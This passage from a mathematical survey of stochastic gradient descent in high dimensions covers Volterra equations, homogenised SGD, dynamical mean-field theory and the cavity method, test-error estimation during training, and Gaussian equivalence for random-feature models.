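As with a single neuron, the $h$'s are jointly normal with covariances given by the overlaps, so the system of equations is closed. A network with $N=4$, $K=2$ and $d=10{,}000$ has 40,000 first-layer weights, but 18 numbers describe its training. When $N=K=1$ and the activation is linear, $Q-2M+r^2$ satisfies the equation for $R$ above.

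For bounded, smooth activations, the overlaps stay within $e^{C\eta t}\sqrt{\eta/d}$ of the solution for some constant $C$. This bound is small whenever $\eta/d$ is small, so the equations also describe low-dimensional problems with very small steps, where the $\eta^2$ term is negligible and the remaining equations do not contain $d$. When $\eta$ is of order one, the $\eta^2$ term can leave the network at a positive test error even where gradient flow would learn the target perfectly.

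In one simulation with two target neurons, all student neurons first turn towards the average of the two target directions and later split evenly between them. The dimension $d$ still matters because random starting weights have overlaps of order $1/\sqrt d$ with the target, and escaping from such a start can take a long time.

### Correlated inputs

So far a few statistics have been enough because the inputs were uncorrelated. If the inputs instead have covariance $\Sigma$, the excess test error of a linear model is $(w-\beta_\star)^\top\Sigma(w-\beta_\star)$. Its rate of change involves the same expression with $\Sigma^2$, whose rate of change involves $\Sigma^3$, and so on.

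One way out is to follow all the directions at once. Let $\lambda_i$ be the eigenvalues of $\Sigma$, $R_i$ the squared error of the weights along the $i$-th eigenvector, and $E=\tau^2+\sum_i\lambda_iR_i$ the test error. Expanding one step as before gives

$$\frac{dR_i}{dt}=-2\eta\lambda_iR_i+\frac{\eta^2}{d}\lambda_iE.$$

The directions affect one another only through $E$. Solving each equation as if $E(t)$ were known, and adding up the results, leaves a single equation for the test error:

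$$E(t)=E_{\text{flow}}(\eta t)+\int_0^tK(t-s)\,E(s)\,ds, \qquad K(t)=\frac{\eta^2}{d}\sum_i\lambda_i^2e^{-2\eta\lambda_it}.$$

Here $E_{\text{flow}}$ is the test error of gradient flow on the expected loss. This is a Volterra equation, meaning that the function depends on an integral over its own past. At time $s$, SGD adds error in proportion to the test error at that time, and training then gradually removes that added error.

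The total weight of the kernel $K$ is $\eta\,\mathrm{tr}\,\Sigma/(2d)$, and the error stays bounded if this is below 1. The stability limit therefore depends on the average eigenvalue, and a single large eigenvalue hardly changes it, whereas in full-batch gradient descent the largest eigenvalue sets the limit.

Collins-Woodfin, Paquette and colleagues (2023), in *Hitting the High-Dimensional Notes*, extend this approach to generalised linear models such as logistic regression, which pass a linear combination of the inputs through a fixed function, and to multi-index targets, where the label depends on a few projections of the input. For inputs with a general covariance, they derive differential equations for the test error and many other statistics, as well as step-size limits for stable training.

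### Inputs that are not Gaussian

In linear regression, if the input coordinates are independent with mean 0, variance 1 and fourth moment $\mu_4$, the mean of $z^2\|x\|^2$ is $R(d-1+\mu_4)$. Replacing the normal distribution, for which $\mu_4 = 3$, with another therefore changes this mean only by a relative amount of order $1/d$, which is negligible when $d$ is large.

Nonlinear models are more delicate. In phase retrieval, where the label is $(w^\star\cdot x)^2$, the equations contain averages such as

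$$\mathbb{E}\big[(w\cdot x)^4\big]=3\|w\|^4+(\mu_4-3)\sum_iw_i^4.$$

If the weights are spread evenly over the coordinates, the last sum is of order $1/d$ and the distribution of the inputs does not matter. If only one weight is nonzero, the sum equals $\|w\|^4$, and inputs that are random signs ($\mu_4=1$) give an average of $\|w\|^4$, a third of the Gaussian value.

Gheissari and Jagannath (2025), in *Universality of high-dimensional scaling limits of stochastic gradient descent*, prove that this pattern is general. Their theorem covers losses that depend on the data through a fixed number of projections, including those of two-layer networks of fixed width. The data may form several clusters, with independent noise in each coordinate. The limiting differential equation depends only on the first two moments of the noise, provided that no coordinate of the starting weights or the cluster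 centres is much larger than $1/\sqrt d$. Each projection is then a sum of many small independent terms, so it is close to normal by the central limit theorem. Most of the proof shows that the weights stay spread across coordinates over order-$d$ steps of training.

Gheissari and Jagannath also prove that the theorem fails for phase retrieval from an initialisation concentrated on a few coordinates, and that the random fluctuations around fixed points do depend on the noise distribution. The theorem assumes independent noise coordinates, so it doesn't explain why Gaussian formulas often work for images, whose pixels are strongly correlated.

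### Diagonal linear networks

In the models so far, the weights act on the data through a few projections. A diagonal linear network instead has two trainable weights, $u_i$ and $v_i$, for every input coordinate, and predicts $\sum_iu_iv_ix_i$. The prediction is linear in the input, but the training problem is not convex. Theorists use these networks to study why gradient methods often converge to sparse solutions.

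For uncorrelated inputs, the excess test error is $\sum_i(u_iv_i-\beta_{\star,i})^2$. Under gradient flow, each term shrinks at a rate proportional to its own $u_i^2+v_i^2$, so the rate of change of the total can't be computed from the total alone, or from the total and a few other statistics. In *High-dimensional Limit of SGD for Diagonal Linear Networks*, García Malaxechebarría, Paquette and colleagues (2026) derive a partial differential equation for the state of the whole network. Over a fixed time horizon, this equation predicts the test error and the curvature of the loss to within a constant times $d^{-\epsilon}$, for any $\epsilon<1/2$.

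Earlier work on these networks needed the step size to vanish, while this result allows fixed values of $\eta$, even above the convergence limit. For noiseless labels and small enough $\eta$, the paper also proves that the test error of its continuous-time model of SGD goes to zero exponentially fast with high probability. It assumes fresh Gaussian inputs with a diagonal covariance.

### Reusing the data in least squares

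In practice SGD passes over a stored data set many times. If each step picks one of the $n$ stored samples at random, this is still fresh-data training, but on a distribution that consists only of the stored samples. That distribution has covariance $\hat\Sigma$, and the expected error on it is the training error.

The earlier calculation carries over if one further replacement is valid. The noise in an SGD step has a covariance of about $\frac1n\sum_ie_i^2\,x_ix_i^\top$, where $e_i$ is the residual on sample $i$. Paquette, Paquette and colleagues (2022), in *Homogenization of SGD in high-dimensions*, replace it by the product of the two averages, $E_{\text{train}}\hat\Sigma$. This gives an equation that they call homogenised SGD:

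$$dW=-\eta\,\hat\Sigma(W-\hat w)\,dt+\eta\sqrt{\frac{E_{\text{train}}(W)}{d}\,\hat\Sigma}\;dB,$$

where $\hat w$ is a least-squares solution and $t$ is again the number of steps divided by $d$. The replacement would fail if a few samples had a large influence on the fit, so the theorem needs conditions on the matrix $XX^\top$ which ensure that every sample plays a similar role. Gaussian linear regression satisfies them with high probability. Over any fixed number of passes, the training and test errors of SGD and of this equation then differ by at most a negative power of $d$. Only such summary numbers agree, and the authors do not expect the weight vectors themselves to match.

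The noise in homogenised SGD depends on the weights only through the training error, so again a Volterra equation determines everything:

$$E_{\text{train}}(t)=E_{\text{train}}^{\text{flow}}(\eta t)+\frac{\eta^2}{d}\int_0^t\mathrm{tr}\big(\hat\Sigma^2e^{-2\eta\hat\Sigma(t-s)}\big)E_{\text{train}}(s)\,ds,$$

$$E_{\text{test}}(t)=E_{\text{test}}^{\text{flow}}(\eta t)+\frac{\eta^2}{d}\int_0^t\mathrm{tr}\big(\Sigma\hat\Sigma e^{-2\eta\hat\Sigma(t-s)}\big)E_{\text{train}}(s)\,ds.$$

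The flow terms are the errors of full-batch gradient flow on the same data. For uncorrelated inputs, the Marchenko–Pastur law gives these errors. Both curves matched a single run of SGD on 4,000 handwritten digits with 2,000 random features.

### What the noise of SGD costs

In least squares, the noise in SGD cannot improve generalisation, though many researchers have suggested that it does so in neural networks. Paquette, Adlam and colleagues (2022), in *Implicit Regularization or Implicit Conditioning?*, point out that the last integral is never negative, so SGD's test error is always at least that of gradient flow at the matching time. The average of the SGD weights over the noise is the gradient-flow solution, and since the squared error is convex, scatter around that solution can only raise the mean error. The argument still holds if the test inputs come from a different distribution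 than the training inputs.

The same team gives the cost after long training exactly. For uncorrelated inputs their formula becomes

$$\frac{\eta\tau^2(1-\gamma)}{2-\eta}\quad(\gamma<1), \qquad 0\quad(\gamma>1).$$

For $\gamma<1$ this is the noise floor of fresh-data training multiplied by $1-\gamma$, because the noise now scales with the training error, which is smaller than the test error. For $\gamma>1$ the model fits every label, so the residuals and the noise both vanish. The table shows the excess test error in the running example, with $n=2d$ samples. The fourth row comes from solving the Volterra equations numerically.

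| Training | Excess test error |
|---|---|
| One pass, $\eta=0.5$ | 0.29 |
| One pass, best step-size schedule | 0.27 |
| Reused data, $\eta=0.5$, to convergence | 0.29 |
| Reused data, $\eta=0.5$, stopped after $4n$ steps | 0.23 |
| Full-batch gradient flow, to convergence | 0.25 |
| Full-batch gradient flow, best stopping time | 0.18 |

Reusing the data helps if training stops in time. SGD noise accounts for about 0.05 of the 0.23, and smaller steps would reduce the noise but make the run longer.

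SGD can still be the better choice because it is often faster. Paquette and colleagues compare it with full-batch gradient descent with momentum, which adds a fraction of the previous step to each new one. Momentum needs a number of passes over the data that grows with the square root of the ratio of the largest to the smallest eigenvalue of $\hat\Sigma$. For SGD, the number grows with the ratio of the average to the smallest eigenvalue. Real data sets often have a few very large eigenvalues, which favours SGD. For uncorrelated Gaussian inputs with $\gamma<1$, SGD needs roughly $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$ times as many passes as momentum, so SGD is faster only with more than two samples per weight. An experiment with a fixed computing budget can therefore find a lower test error for SGD simply because SGD trained further.

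These conclusions apply to convex problems. García Malaxechebarría and colleagues cite earlier work on diagonal linear networks in which SGD reached better solutions than gradient descent. Diffusions also approximate SGD less reliably when the model is nonlinear. *High-Dimensional Limit of Stochastic Gradient Flow via Dynamical Mean-Field Theory* derives equations for a diffusion that approximates SGD on reused data, and recovers the fresh-data and linear-regression equations as special cases. But Fan and Wang (2026), in *High-dimensional learning dynamics of multi-pass Stochastic Gradient Descent in multi-index models*, show that outside such special cases the exact limit of SGD differs from both diffusions and gradient flow.

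## Training repeatedly on the same data

After one pass over a data set, the weights depend on every sample in it, so they no longer have the independence from the next training sample that kept the fresh-data equations simple. The model's predictions are typically closer to the labels on these samples than on new ones, and the size of this gap depends on the whole history of training.

Linear regression with squared error avoids the difficulty because the problem splits along the eigenvectors of $\hat\Sigma$. With another loss or a nonlinear activation there is no such split, and one has to track how the weights depend on the data. Dynamical mean-field theory (DMFT), which physicists developed for disordered magnets, does this by replacing the training run with a random process for one typical weight. The process has memory, meaning that its rate of change depends on its own past. Linear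 regression is still the best place to derive the equations, because the answer is already known.

### Adding one feature and one sample

Rescale the errors of the weights to $h_j=\sqrt d\,(\beta_{\star,j}-w_j)$, so that a typical $h_j$ is of order one and the excess test error is the average of $h_j^2$. Gradient flow from zero weights then reads

$$e_i=\frac{1}{\sqrt d}\sum_{j=1}^d x_{ij}h_j+\varepsilon_i, \qquad \frac{dh_j}{dt}=-\frac{\gamma}{\sqrt d}\sum_{i=1}^n x_{ij}e_i,$$

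where $e_i$ is the residual on sample $i$. The errors drive the residuals and the residuals drive the errors, both through the same matrix $X$. Bordelon and Pehlevan untangle the two with the cavity argument, which asks what happens when a large system gains one more variable.

Suppose the system gains a feature, numbered 0, with new inputs $x_{i0}$ that are independent of everything so far. Each old residual receives an extra input $x_{i0}h_0(t)/\sqrt d$. To first order it changes to

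$$\tilde e_i(t)=e_i(t)+\frac{1}{\sqrt d}\sum_{k=1}^n\int_0^t A_{ik}(t,s)\,x_{k0}\,h_0(s)\,ds,$$

where $A_{ik}(t,s)$ is the change in residual $i$ at time $t$ per unit of a brief push to residual $k$ at time $s$. Putting the changed residuals into the equation for $h_0$ gives

$$\frac{dh_0}{dt}=-\frac{\gamma}{\sqrt d}\sum_{i}x_{i0}e_i(t)-\frac{\gamma}{d}\int_0^t\sum_{i,k}x_{i0}A_{ik}(t,s)x_{k0}\,h_0(s)\,ds.$$

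The old residuals $e_i$ do not depend on the new inputs, so the first sum has many independent terms. As a function of time, it tends to a Gaussian process, a random function whose values at any set of times are jointly normal. Its covariance between times $t$ and $s$ is $\gamma C_e(t,s)$, where $C_e(t,s)$ is the average of $e_i(t)e_i(s)$ over the samples.

The double sum is a quadratic form in the new inputs, whose matrix is independent of them. Like the quadratic forms in earlier sections, it concentrates around its trace with an error of order $n^{-1/2}$. This leaves the response function $R_e(t,s)$, the average of $A_{ii}(t,s)$ over the samples, multiplying the past value $h_0(s)$.

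With a nonlinear loss, the expansion of $\tilde e_i$ also has second-order terms, which shift each residual by order $1/d$. Even if all $n$ of these shifts had the same sign as the inputs that multiply them, they would add only order $1/\sqrt d$ to the equation for $h_0$, so they are negligible. The first-order shifts are also small, but each contains the same $x_{i0}$ that multiplies it, so their $n$ contributions add up to order one.

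Adding a sample works the same way. Its residual $e_0$ changes every old error $h_j$ by order $1/\sqrt d$, and these changes feed back into $e_0$. The result is a Gaussian process $v(t)$ minus a memory term. The covariance of $v$, $C_h(t,s)$, is the average of $h_j(t)h_j(s)$ over the features.

### The closed equations

Nothing distinguishes the added feature and sample from the others, so for large $n$ and $d$ every feature follows the law of $h_0$, every sample follows the law of $e_0$, and averages over them become expected values. This closes the system:

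$$\frac{dh}{dt}=u(t)-\int_0^tR_e(t,s)\,h(s)\,ds, \qquad u\ \text{with covariance}\ \gamma C_e,$$

$$e(t)=v(t)+\varepsilon-\gamma\int_0^tR_h(t,s)\,e(s)\,ds, \qquad v\ \text{with covariance}\ C_h,$$

$$C_h(t,s)=\mathbb E[h(t)h(s)],\quad C_e(t,s)=\mathbb E[e(t)e(s)],\quad R_h(t,s)=\frac{\partial h(t)}{\partial u(s)},\quad R_e(t,s)=\frac{\partial e(t)}{\partial v(s)}.$$

The starting value $h(0)$ is a typical coordinate of the rescaled target, with mean square $r^2$. The correlation functions $C$ measure how alike the system is at two times, and the response functions $R$ measure how a small push at time $s$ changes it at time $t$. (One displayed version of these equations in Bordelon and Pehlevan's notes omits the factor $\gamma$ in the covariance of $u$, which their derivation includes.)

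Both errors are values of the correlation functions at equal times:

$$E_{\text{test}}(t)=C_h(t,t)+\tau^2, \qquad E_{\text{train}}(t)=C_e(t,t).$$

The equation for $e$ also shows why training and test error differ. The quantity $v(t)+\varepsilon$ is the residual the sample would have if it had been left out of training, and its mean square is the test error. The memory term is the sample's influence on its own residual through the weights.

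For this model the response functions depend only on the time difference $t-s$. Taking Laplace transforms, which turn the memory integrals into products, gives

$$\hat R_h(z)=\frac{1}{z+\hat R_e(z)}, \qquad \hat R_e(z)=\frac{1}{1+\gamma\hat R_h(z)}.$$

Eliminating $\hat R_e$ gives the quadratic equation for the trace of the resolvent, from which the Marchenko–Pastur law and the closed-form error curve follow. It also follows that the response function $R_h(t,0)$ is the average of $e^{-\lambda t}$ over the eigenvalues, which tends to $1-1/\gamma$ as $t\to\infty$ if $\gamma>1$ and to zero otherwise. Each data set gives a different draw of $u$, and averaging over these draws leaves $R_h(t,0)\,h(0)$, so the bias is $r^2R_h(t,0)^2$.

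### Two steps by hand

The same equations hold for gradient descent with a finite step size $\eta$, with sums in place of integrals. Two steps are enough to see the memory at work. After one step,

$$h_1=(1-\eta)h_0+\eta u_0, \qquad e_1=v_1+\varepsilon-\eta\gamma e_0,$$

where the subscripts now count steps. Here $u_0$ has variance $\gamma(r^2+\tau^2)$, so the mean square of $h_1$ is the one-step formula derived earlier, and the term $\eta\gamma e_0$ is the share of its own label that each training sample receives back. The second step gives

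$$h_2=(1-\eta)h_1+\eta u_1+\eta^2\gamma h_0.$$

This step differs from a step on fresh samples in two ways. The last term puts back part of the original error, and the noises $u_0$ and $u_1$ are correlated because the same chance correlations between irrelevant inputs and labels push the weights the same way at both steps. In the running example ($\gamma=0.5$, $r^2=1$, $\tau^2=0.25$) with $\eta=0.5$, the correlation coefficient between $u_0$ and $u_1$ is 0.65.

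| Steps | Excess test error, $n$ new samples at each step | Excess test error, same $n$ samples | Training error, same $n$ samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.250 |
| 1 | 0.406 | 0.406 | 0.359 |
| 2 | 0.184 | 0.279 | 0.235 |

The value 0.279 agrees with the exact average over the Marchenko–Pastur law. The comparison shows how wrong the fresh-data formula would be, after only two steps, for a run that reuses its samples. It is not evidence against reusing data, because the run with new samples has seen twice as much data by the second step.

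With new samples at each step, the typical coordinate follows a much simpler rule, shrinking by a known factor and gaining independent normal noise each time. Gerbelot, Troiani and colleagues (2022), in *Rigorous dynamical mean field theory for stochastic gradient descent methods*, prove this for a general loss before treating the harder case, and a single simulated run with only $n=50$ and $d=100$ matches the formula almost perfectly.

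### Inputs with unequal variances

When the input coordinates have different variances $\lambda_k$, the features are no longer interchangeable and each has its own process. Bordelon and Pehlevan obtain, for the unscaled error along direction $k$,

$$\frac{dh_k}{dt}=u_k(t)-\lambda_k\int_0^tR_e(t,s)\,h_k(s)\,ds,$$

with noise of covariance $\lambda_kC_e/n$. All the directions share the same $R_e$ and $C_e$, which is the only way they affect one another.

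They apply this to power laws, which are common in real data. Let $\lambda_k$ fall like $k^{-a}$, and let the part of the target outside the $k$ largest directions fall like $k^{-a\chi}$, where $\chi$ describes how easy the target is. The excess test error without label noise is then roughly

$$c_1t^{-\chi}+c_2n^{-a\chi}$$

for some constants $c_1$ and $c_2$. The first term is the part of the target that training has not yet reached, and the second is the part that $n$ samples cannot resolve. They are comparable at about $t=n^a$, after which more training hardly helps. With $a=1.5$ and 10,000 samples, that is around $t=10^6$, give or take the constants. Researchers fit the same functional form to the losses of language models of different sizes. The mean-field equations are not exact for such inputs, since only a limited number of directions matter at any given $n$, but they become more accurate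 as $n$ grows.

### Nonlinear losses and small networks

For a general loss the cavity argument goes through with one change, which is that the model's predictions on the training samples need not be normal. Let $\omega$ be a typical weight multiplied by $\sqrt d$, $\omega_\star$ the matching coordinate of the target, $p(t)$ the prediction on a typical training sample, and $\ell(t)$ the derivative of the loss with respect to that prediction. The equations are

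$$\frac{d\omega}{dt}=u(t)-\Gamma(t)\,\omega(t)-\int_0^tR_\ell(t,s)\,\omega(s)\,ds-R_\star(t)\,\omega_\star,$$

$$p(t)=q(t)-\gamma\int_0^tR_\omega(t,s)\,\ell(s)\,ds.$$

Here $q(t)$ is the model's prediction on a new input, $\Gamma(t)$ is the average second derivative of the loss, and $R_\star(t)$ measures how the loss derivative responds to the target's projection. The noise $u$ has covariance $\gamma\,\mathbb E[\ell(t)\ell(s)]$, and $q$ has covariance $\mathbb E[\omega(t)\omega(s)]$. A two-layer network with $k$ hidden neurons has the same equations, with $k$ numbers in place of each $\omega$, $p$ and $q$, if $k$ stays fixed as $n$ and $d$ grow.

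Celentano, Cheng and Montanari (2021), in *The high-dimensional asymptotics of first order methods with random data*, explain the noise $u$ and both memory integrals by replacing the gradient with its expected value, which removes all three terms and leaves gradient flow on the expected loss. When samples are plentiful, the noise is of order $\sqrt\gamma$ and the memory of order $\gamma$, so the noise is the larger correction for finite data. They also point out that the memory comes from tracking a single coordinate. Given the data, the full weight vector follows an ordinary differential equation, so its next move depends only on its current position. Once we average over the data and keep one coordinate, its current value is no longer enough to predict its next move.

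### From the cavity argument to proofs

The cavity argument assumes that the correlation and response functions stop fluctuating as the system grows, and it does not account for how small errors build up over time. Celentano and colleagues closed these gaps for gradient flow. Their theorem covers any fixed number $k$ of weight vectors, in the limit where $n/d$ tends to a constant, up to any fixed time. The inputs must have independent, identically distributed sub-Gaussian coordinates with mean zero. The loss need not be convex, but its derivative must have bounded slope, which excludes, for example, the squared loss for phase retrieval, whose derivative is cubic in the prediction.

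The proof uses approximate message passing, the family of algorithms that includes the earlier compressed sensing example. These algorithms multiply alternately by $X$ and $X^\top$, as gradient descent does, but at every step they subtract a correction that cancels the memory of earlier multiplications. An existing theorem shows that the corrected iterates behave like signal plus Gaussian noise, with a noise covariance that follows a simple recursion. Gradient descent has no such correction, but the correction is a known combination of earlier iterates, so adding it back to the message passing iterates gives exactly those of gradient descent. The theorem therefore extends to gradient descent in discrete time. To reach continuous time, Celentano and colleagues show that the equations define a contraction, a map that brings any two candidate solutions closer together. This proves that the solution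 exists and is unique, and that the discrete solutions converge to it as the step size goes to zero.

For sub-Gaussian inputs, their theorem covers only averages of bounded functions of the trajectory, which excludes the squared error used to measure generalisation. With Gaussian inputs, the same proof extends to functions that grow quadratically, as the test error requires.

Gerbelot and colleagues used a more direct method that also covers SGD. Suppose the inputs are Gaussian and training has run for $t$ steps. So far, training has used $X$ only through products of $X$ and $X^\top$ with a few vectors. Given those products, $X$ has the same distribution as a known part plus an independent copy of $X$ restricted to the directions not yet used. The known part produces the memory terms at the next step, and the independent copy produces new noise. Induction over the steps then gives the full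 equations.

Extra randomness is easy to add to this argument, so the theorem covers momentum, gradient descent with added noise, and SGD that includes each sample in a batch with a fixed probability. The inputs may be correlated, and the derivative of the loss may grow like a polynomial. The batch must be a fixed fraction of the data set, and the numbers of weight vectors and steps must not grow with $n$. In a simulation with $d=1{,}000$, $n=900$ and a logistic loss, the equations predicted how well the weights aligned with the target for several step sizes and batch sizes.

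Neither theorem states how large the error is at a given size. Han and Xu prove the explicit bound described earlier, for gradient descent in discrete time on models whose label depends on one projection of the input plus noise. The input coordinates must be independent and sub-Gaussian but need not be Gaussian or identically distributed. The result covers polynomially growing functions of the iterates, including the squared error. With smoother losses it also holds for each individual weight, whereas the earlier theorems describe only averages over the weights. The number of steps can grow with the dimension $d$, but the bound as proved vanishes only if that number grows more slowly than $\log\log d$, which is 2.6 for a million dimensions.

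Han and Imaizumi (2025), in *Precise Gradient Descent Training Dynamics for Finite-Width Multi-Layer Neural Networks*, extend the theory to networks of any fixed depth and width, with all layers trained at once on a single-index target. Again $n$ and $d$ grow in proportion, the input coordinates are independent and sub-Gaussian, and the result describes each fixed training step. First-layer weights keep random Gaussian fluctuations, as in linear regression, while the weights of deeper layers converge to fixed numbers. This is because a first-layer weight vector has $d$ entries, whose small errors add up, while a deeper layer has a bounded number of weights, and each of its gradients is an average over $n$ samples.

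The existing theorems did not allow weights that depend on all the samples at once, as those in deeper layers do. Han and Imaizumi replace these weights with their limits, one step at a time, and show that the replacement changes little. They also find that the trained network still acts like a single-index function with added noise. It depends on the input through a few projections, whose directions combine the target direction with the starting weights.

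To justify fixed width, they list real models, such as an image classifier of width 2,048 trained on 1.3 million images, each with about 150,000 input values. The width is small by comparison, but the pixels of an image are far from independent.

For SGD with small batches, *High-Dimensional Limit of Stochastic Gradient Flow via Dynamical Mean-Field Theory* proves that equations of the same type describe stochastic gradient flow, a diffusion that in general only approximates SGD. Many nonlinear targets take longer to learn than the training times these theorems cover.

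### Estimating the test error during training

The equation for a training residual, read backwards, is a recipe for estimating the test error without a test set. The left-out residual $v+\varepsilon$ equals the training residual plus the memory term, and everything in the memory term comes from residuals that training has already computed. For linear regression with step size $\eta$, this gives

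$$\hat E_{\text{test}}(t)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\Big(e_i(t)+\eta\gamma\sum_{s<t}R_h(t,s)\,e_i(s)\Big)^2.$$

After one step the correction is $\eta\gamma y_i$, which also turned the training error into the test error in the one-step example. After two steps with $\eta=0.5$ and $\gamma=0.5$, it is $0.25\,(e_i(1)+0.5\,e_i(0))$. This correction raises the average squared residual from 0.235 to 0.529, the test error that corresponds to the excess of 0.279 in the table.

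In linear regression with squared loss and no penalty, the numbers $R_h(t,s)$ depend only on $\gamma$ and the step size, so one can calculate them before training starts. With other losses they depend on the unknown target. Han and Xu estimate them from the training run, using the second derivative of the loss at each sample's current prediction. At every step, their algorithm outputs the weights and an estimate of the test error, and they prove that the estimate's error tends to zero. The test error can use a different loss from training, which matters in classification, where one usually wants to know the fraction of wrong labels. Earlier estimators of this kind covered only linear models with Gaussian inputs and needed changes for each new loss. After a related correction, each weight equals a multiple of the corresponding target weight plus normal noise. In linear regression the multiple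 is 1, which gives confidence intervals for the target weights even if training stops early.

Han and Imaizumi extend the estimate of the test error to multilayer networks. Their algorithm does not require the function that produced the labels, and it works whether or not training converges. One could therefore use it to decide when to stop training or to compare step sizes without setting any data aside.

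One drawback of the correction above is that it uses the same factor $\gamma$ for every sample, which is right only if $\|x_i\|^2/n$ is close to $\gamma$ for all of them. If some inputs have much larger norms than others, the estimate is already wrong for those samples after one step. A validation set requires no such assumption, although it leaves fewer samples for training.

The other drawback is the amount of computation. At step $t$, Han and Xu's algorithm needs about $nt^2$ operations in addition to the roughly $nd$ operations of the gradient step. Ignoring constants, with $d=1{,}000$ the estimate takes as many operations as the gradient at about step 32 and a thousand times as many at step 1,000. Squared loss needs much less computation because the second derivative is the same for every sample, so one small matrix calculation is enough for all of them. Han and Xu report that using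 squared loss even for logistic regression greatly reduces computation and gives confidence intervals similar to those from the usual loss.

### The cost of solving equations with memory

The equations depend on $n$ and $d$ only through their ratio, but solving them still takes a lot of computation. The correlation and response functions each depend on two times, so a run of $K$ steps requires tables with about $K^2$ entries. In linear regression, everything is Gaussian and one can fill in the tables directly. For other losses, the averages over the non-Gaussian predictions usually have to come from simulated paths of the random process, and each step of a path requires a sum over all its earlier steps.

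Gerbelot and colleagues start from a guess for the tables, simulate paths with it, recompute the tables from those paths, and repeat until the tables stop changing. In one example they used more than 2,500 paths per round and mixed 70% of the new tables with 30% of the old. For 1,000 steps, the memory sums for 2,500 paths take over a billion operations per round, and the response functions take more. Running gradient descent with $n=d=1{,}000$ for 1,000 steps takes about two billion, so solving the equations is not necessarily a faster way to get one error curve. But the solution has no finite-size error, and one can analyse how it depends on $\gamma$, the step size or the noise. The solver works well only for relatively short training runs, and finding a numerical scheme that stays stable at long times is an old unsolved problem.

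## When nonlinear features behave like linear ones

The equations with memory cover networks whose width stays fixed while $n$ and $d$ grow. When the width grows too, the case that theorists understand best is the random feature model, which trains only the output weights. The network is

$$f(x)=a\cdot\sigma(Wx),$$

where $W$ has $N$ fixed random rows $w_i$ of length one, the activation $\sigma$ acts on each entry, and $a$ holds the $N$ output weights. The model is linear in $a$, so the methods for linear regression would apply if the features $\sigma(w_i\cdot x)$ were Gaussian. They are not, but in the proportional limit the training and test errors come out as if they were.

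### The Hermite expansion

With standard normal inputs, each $w_i\cdot x$ is a standard normal variable $z$. The Hermite polynomials are uncorrelated with one another under this distribution. Scaled to mean square one, the constant and the first three after it are

$$h_0=1,\qquad h_1=z,\qquad h_2=\frac{z^2-1}{\sqrt2},\qquad h_3=\frac{z^3-3z}{\sqrt6}.$$

Any function with a finite mean square is a sum of them, $\sigma(z)=\sum_k c_kh_k(z)$ with $c_k=\mathbb E[\sigma(z)h_k(z)]$, and the squares $c_k^2$ add up to $\mathbb E[\sigma(z)^2]$. For the ReLU activation, $\max(z,0)$, this gives:

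| Degree | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 and above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient $c_k$ | 0.399 | 0.500 | 0.282 | 0 | |
| Share of the mean square | 32% | 50% | 16% | 0% | 2% |

So half of the ReLU function, measured this way, is linear. For unit vectors $v$ and $w$, the expansion has one more property, on which the rest of this section depends:

$$\mathbb E\big[h_j(v\cdot x)\,h_k(w\cdot x)\big]=\begin{cases}(v\cdot w)^k & j=k,\\ 0 & j\neq k.\end{cases}$$

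For a single-index target $y=g(u\cdot x)+\varepsilon$, the function $g$ also has a Hermite expansion, $g=\sum_kg_kh_k$. The information exponent is the smallest degree $k\ge1$ with $g_k\neq0$. The function $z^2=1+\sqrt2\,h_2$ has exponent 2. The cubic $z^3=3h_1+\sqrt6\,h_3$ has exponent 1 because of its linear part, and subtracting $3z$ raises the exponent to 3. Labels are correlated with the input itself exactly when the exponent is 1. The exponent also affects how long gradient descent takes to find $u$ from a random start, which a later section covers.

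### Gaussian equivalence

Let $\mu_0=c_0$, $\mu_1=c_1$ and $\mu_2=(c_2^2+c_3^2+\dots)^{1/2}$. Gaussian equivalence is the statement that one can make the replacement

$$\sigma(Wx)\;\longrightarrow\;\mu_0\mathbf 1+\mu_1Wx+\mu_2\,\xi$$

for every training and test input without changing the limits of the training and test errors. Here $\mathbf 1$ is the all-ones vector, and $\xi$ is a vector of $N$ independent standard normal numbers, drawn afresh for each input and independent of it. The labels stay as they were. For ReLU, $\mu_0=0.399$, $\mu_1=0.5$ and $\mu_2=0.301$.

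Several groups had used this equivalence as a conjecture before Hu and Lu (2020) proved it, in *Universality Laws for High-Dimensional Learning with Random Features*, for single-index labels, convex losses and strongly convex penalties such as ridge. Their theorem assumes Gaussian inputs, Gaussian first-layer weights and an odd, smooth activation. Simulations suggest that the equivalence holds more widely. With ReLU, which is not odd, the nonlinear model and its Gaussian replacement had nearly the same errors over a range of widths, even at $d=200$ and $n=600$.

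### Why the higher degrees turn into noise

By the property above, the features of neurons $i$ and $j$ have the second moment

$$\mathbb E\big[\sigma(w_i\cdot x)\,\sigma(w_j\cdot x)\big]=\sum_kc_k^2\,(w_i\cdot w_j)^k.$$

Random directions in high dimensions are nearly orthogonal, so the overlap $w_i\cdot w_j$ between two different neurons is of order $1/\sqrt d$. At $d=300$ this is about 0.058, and its square is about 0.003. When $i=j$, the overlap and all its powers equal one. The degree-$k$ term therefore contributes $c_k^2$ times a matrix with ones on the diagonal and off-diagonal entries that shrink quickly as $k$ increases.

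Small entries alone do not justify dropping a matrix, so we have to look at operator norms. Take $N=d=300$.

For the degree-1 term, $\mu_1Wx$, the off-diagonal part of $WW^\top$ has an operator norm of about 3 and does not vanish as the size grows.

For degree 2, the off-diagonal entries are all positive, with average $1/d$. A matrix with $1/d$ in every entry has operator norm $N/d=1$, so this part does not vanish either. It comes from the length of the input. Averaged over random directions $w$, $h_2(w\cdot x)$ equals $(\|x\|^2/d-1)/\sqrt2$, so all the neurons shift together when an input is unusually long. The shift points along $\mathbf 1$, and Wen, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *When does Gaussian equivalence fail and how to fix it*, absorb it into the much larger constant term. Once we remove the average, the off-diagonal part has an operator norm of about 0.16, which falls like $1/\sqrt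 d$. Odd activations such as tanh avoid the problem because their even coefficients are all zero.

The off-diagonal parts of the higher degrees also vanish, so degrees 2 and above contribute only $c_2^2+c_3^2+\dots=\mu_2^2$ times the identity, which is the covariance of $\mu_2\xi$.

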